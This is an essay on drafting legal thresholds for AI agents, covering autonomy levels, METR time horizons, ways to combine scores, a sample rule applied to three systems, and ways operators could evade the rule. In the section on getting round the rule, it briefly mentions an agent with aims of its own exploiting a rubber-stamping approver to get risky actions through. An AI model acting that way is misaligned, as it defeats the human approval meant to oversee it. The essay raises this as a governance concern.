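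Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work, and at level 2 a collaborator who shares it. At level 3 the user is a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, and at level 4 an approver who steps in only when the agent is stuck or proposes a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer who can watch the agent or switch it off. A drafter needs to know about both autonomy and agency, which Feng and colleagues treat as separate. On their account, agency depends partly on tools, so an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency.

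The paper also proposes that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may run, with the certificate lapsing if the agent's tools or surroundings change. To find an agent's level, testers would first give it tasks with no help, then add more help in each round until it succeeded. The paper doesn't report running this test, which is flawed for legal purposes because it measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the law has to consider how much supervision the agent gets. An agent that fails without constant help would be rated level 1 even if its owner left it running alone all week. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, nonetheless adopts all five levels, which suggests that they are convenient but not that they track harm.

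In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They rated four real systems by their own judgement. Their efficacy score combines how much an agent can change with the kind of environment it acts in, so full control of a simulated world and slight influence over a physical one both score 3. They say these weightings may need adjusting. Their list of environments covers simulated worlds, physical ones and those that the agent affects through human intermediaries. An agent that moves money through a bank's computers doesn't fit any of these well.

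The measure with the most data behind it is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with 50% success, measured by how long a human expert would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. But a time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is not the length of time an agent can act alone, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A regulator also can't tell from a time horizon whether anyone is supervising the agent.

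Several people have checked METR's earlier estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured human time and used an expert's value. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

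Such errors matter a lot near a legal line. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the law had drawn a line at 24 hours, nobody could have said which side the model was on. Horizons may also be very different on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Time horizons are therefore good evidence that AI is improving fast, but a poor way to decide whether a particular operator has a duty.

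### Combining several scores

If a measure has several dimensions, the drafters need a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can decide who has duties. Suppose a regulator scores agents from 0 to 10 on how long they run alone, how much they can spend or change, and how freely they can start other agents. One agent scores (9, 2, 2) and another (4, 4, 5).

| Rule | (9, 2, 2) | (4, 4, 5) | Result |
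|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 13 | 13 | A tie |
| Multiply the scores | 36 | 80 | The second ranks higher |
| Any score of 8 or more | Yes | No | Only the first has duties |

Adding the scores assumes that a point on one dimension makes up for a missing point on another. An extra point for running time then counts the same whether the agent can spend no money or a large amount.

Multiplying assumes that each dimension increases the harm from the others, which is true of some harms. An agent that makes twice as many unchecked purchases, and can spend twice as much on each, can lose four times as much money. But a zero on any dimension also makes the whole score zero, which is right for an agent that can't spend or change anything but wrong for one that merely can't start other agents.

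The third rule assumes that an extreme value on one measure is dangerous by itself. This is plausible for spending but not for running time, since an agent that only reads weather reports for a month hurts nobody.

Adding and multiplying also require scores that stand for amounts. The five levels of Feng and colleagues are in order, but an approver at level 4 doesn't have twice as much of anything as a collaborator at level 2. If the regulator relabelled the score of 2 as 3 and the old 3 as 3.5, the order of the scores would stay the same, but the first agent's product would rise from 36 to 81 and overtake the second's 80. Only the "8 or more" rule would still give the same answer.

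The same thing happens with real scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo self-driving car 4, 4, 4 and 2, for a total of 14, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools 3, 3, 4 and 3, for a total of 13. If generality, the last score, counted double, the two would tie at 16. To learn which weighting is right, the drafters would need data on the harm that such systems cause, because studying the car more closely won't show it.

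### How fast a capability line dates

The drafters might decide to regulate only agents well beyond today's and set the cutoff at four times the longest current time horizon. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, so the cutoff would be 108 hours. That is two doublings away, and at 3.6 months per doubling, the best models would reach it in 7.2 months, around the end of June 2027.

A cutoff at *k* times today's best lasts 3.6 × log₂ *k* months. A tenfold margin lasts about 12 months and a hundredfold margin about 24. A 10% error in the doubling time hardly matters, since it changes the 7.2 months for a fourfold margin to 6.5 or 7.9. If progress slowed to its pace between 2019 and 2025, which Cotra puts at a little less than two doublings a year, the fourfold margin would last slightly more than a year.

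Legislatures often take longer than that. If a bill needs 18 months to go from first draft to taking effect, horizons double five times and grow 32-fold. A line that drafters set at four times the best model's horizon would then take effect at an eighth of the best model's horizon. Forecasting doesn't solve this, because specialists get it wrong too. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a longest horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too low.

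A line based on what an operator allows an agent to do should last longer, because a $50,000 loss caused by an agent will do about as much damage next year as it would today. The line will still need review as agents improve.

### A sample rule

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. A legislature would have to replace them with numbers its own evidence supports.

1. An "AI agent" is software that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each action. Agents that work together on a task count as one agent, including any that another agent started.
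2. Three facts about an agent's settings matter:
   - Time: it can run for more than 8 hours without an effective approval.
   - Power: without an effective approval, it can spend more than $1,000 or change a live system, meaning one that people outside the operator's organisation are using.
   - Spread: it can start other agents without an effective approval.
3. An approval is effective if the person who gives it has enough information, time and authority to refuse. Stopping and restarting an agent on the same task does not reset the clock.
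4. Basic tier: if any two of the facts are true, the law presumes that the operator must keep a log of the agent's actions for a year and name a person who can stop it.
5. Full tier: if all three facts are true, or if the agent can spend more than $50,000 without an effective approval, the law presumes that the operator must also register the agent, test the means of stopping it every month and report serious losses within three days.
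6. An operator can rebut the presumption by showing that the agent could not cost other people more than $2,000 (basic tier) or $50,000 (full tier) before the named person stopped it. The regulator can place any other agent in a tier by showing, with written reasons, that it could.
7. These duties fall on operators. The rule does not decide whether an agent is a legal person or whether anybody owes it anything.
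8. The legislature must review the three facts and all the numbers one year after the rule takes effect, and every two years after that.

The definition borrows from *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which also includes agents that other agents create and groups of agents that act together. Counting facts avoids the problem with scales, because nobody has to decide how many hours are worth $1,000. But it assumes that any one of the facts is usually tolerable alone. That is doubtful for large sums, so the $50,000 test applies without the other facts. The time limit is 8 hours instead of the bill's original 24 because a manager who checked on an agent every morning would keep it under 24, even if it ran unwatched all night.

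### Applying it to three systems

A plumbing firm uses an invoice assistant to draft payments, and the bookkeeper checks each one against the job sheet before sending it. The assistant works for twenty minutes at a time and can't start other agents. None of the facts in the rule applies, so the firm has no duties under it.

A pharmacy chain leaves a purchasing agent running from Friday evening to Monday morning with $100,000 to spend, and the agent starts a separate agent to bargain with each supplier. All three facts are true, so the full tier applies. The chain would find this hard to rebut, because mistakes over the weekend could leave suppliers with cancelled orders and patients without medicine.

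The third system is borderline. A charity has an agent that spends seven hours a night on one long job, repairing the live website where people book a community hall. The agent can't spend money or start other agents. Each morning a volunteer reads a two-line summary and clicks "continue".

The power fact is true because the public uses the website. The time fact depends on whether the volunteer's click is an effective approval. If it is, the clock restarts every morning and the charity has no duties. If it isn't, the agent has run for 14 hours by the second morning and the basic tier applies. The volunteer has the time and authority to refuse, but two lines may not give her enough information to decide whether she should.

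The number 8 has only moved the borderline case to the word "effective", which is vague. But the rule limits how much depends on the answer, since the basic tier requires only a log and a name. The charity may also be able to rebut the presumption. If it backs up the website every hour and can show that a night of lost bookings would cost the hall's users at most $800, it has no duties, however "effective" is read.

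### How people could get round the rule, and how it could misfire

Rubber-stamped approvals are the obvious way round the time limit. Feng and colleagues list them as an unsolved problem, and add that an agent with aims of its own might exploit a bored approver to get risky actions through. A log records how quickly a person approves requests, but quick approval is weak evidence of rubber-stamping because some requests are easy. A better test would be to plant requests that a careful person would refuse, such as a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist. If an approver lets through 15 out of 20, the approvals are not effective. The regulator would have to run such tests at randomly chosen firms, because an operator that relies on approvals to stay outside the rule may have no duty to keep a log.

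The $50,000 line gives operators a reason to set budgets of $49,000. A regulator with data from payment companies could check whether agents' budgets bunch just below the line, as Hansen did with drivers' alcohol readings. Many honest firms will choose $50,000 because it is a round number, so the regulator should compare the bunching there with the bunching at $40,000, or with budgets from before the rule. An operator could also divide the money among agents at several companies it controls. The rule counts those as one agent if they work on the same task, but an inspector would have to trace who owns the companies.

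The live-system test is likely to give wrong or inconsistent results in ordinary inspections. It covers an agent that can only correct spelling on a public website, though the operator can rebut the presumption. Inspectors may also disagree about what an agent can change, as Cihon and colleagues' raters did. The regulator can check this by having two inspectors separately assess the same sample of agents. If they agree no better than those raters did on actions, the wording needs to change before anyone pays a fine under it.

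The spread test could stop being useful very quickly. Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings. If a popular kit began to let every agent start helpers by default, the spread fact would be true of nearly all agents, and the basic tier would apply to any agent with just one of the other two facts. Random samples would show this. If the share of agents that can start others rose from 30% to 95%, the legislature could limit the test to agents that can start an unlimited number. An operator could also try to avoid the test by having an ordinary timer, rather than the agent, start the helpers. The model provider's records would still show dozens of sessions running at once under one account.

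Some operators won't know that they have an agent to report. Blycha and colleagues believe that people in most organisations already use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. The regulator can't find these agents in the logs of firms that comply, so it needs to investigate losses. If it looks into 100 serious losses caused by agents and 40 involve agents that met the test but had no log, it has an enforcement problem. If 40 involve agents for which only one of the three facts was true, the line is in the wrong place. That second group would include an agent that can spend $40,000 in a minute but can't start others, and the rule's failure to cover such agents is the gap that most needs watching.

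If the regulator accepts nine out of ten rebuttals, the trigger is too broad and mostly produces paperwork. If large companies succeed much more often than small ones with similar agents, it may be because they can afford better experts. And if exempted agents cause losses above the amounts their operators predicted, the regulator is accepting estimates that are too low.

The legislature may also let the review date pass. If the numbers lapsed automatically then, opponents could repeal the rule by delaying the review, so it is safer to keep the numbers in force. The regulator should have to publish its findings on approvals, budgets, inspections, losses and rebuttals by the review date, whether or not the legislature has acted.
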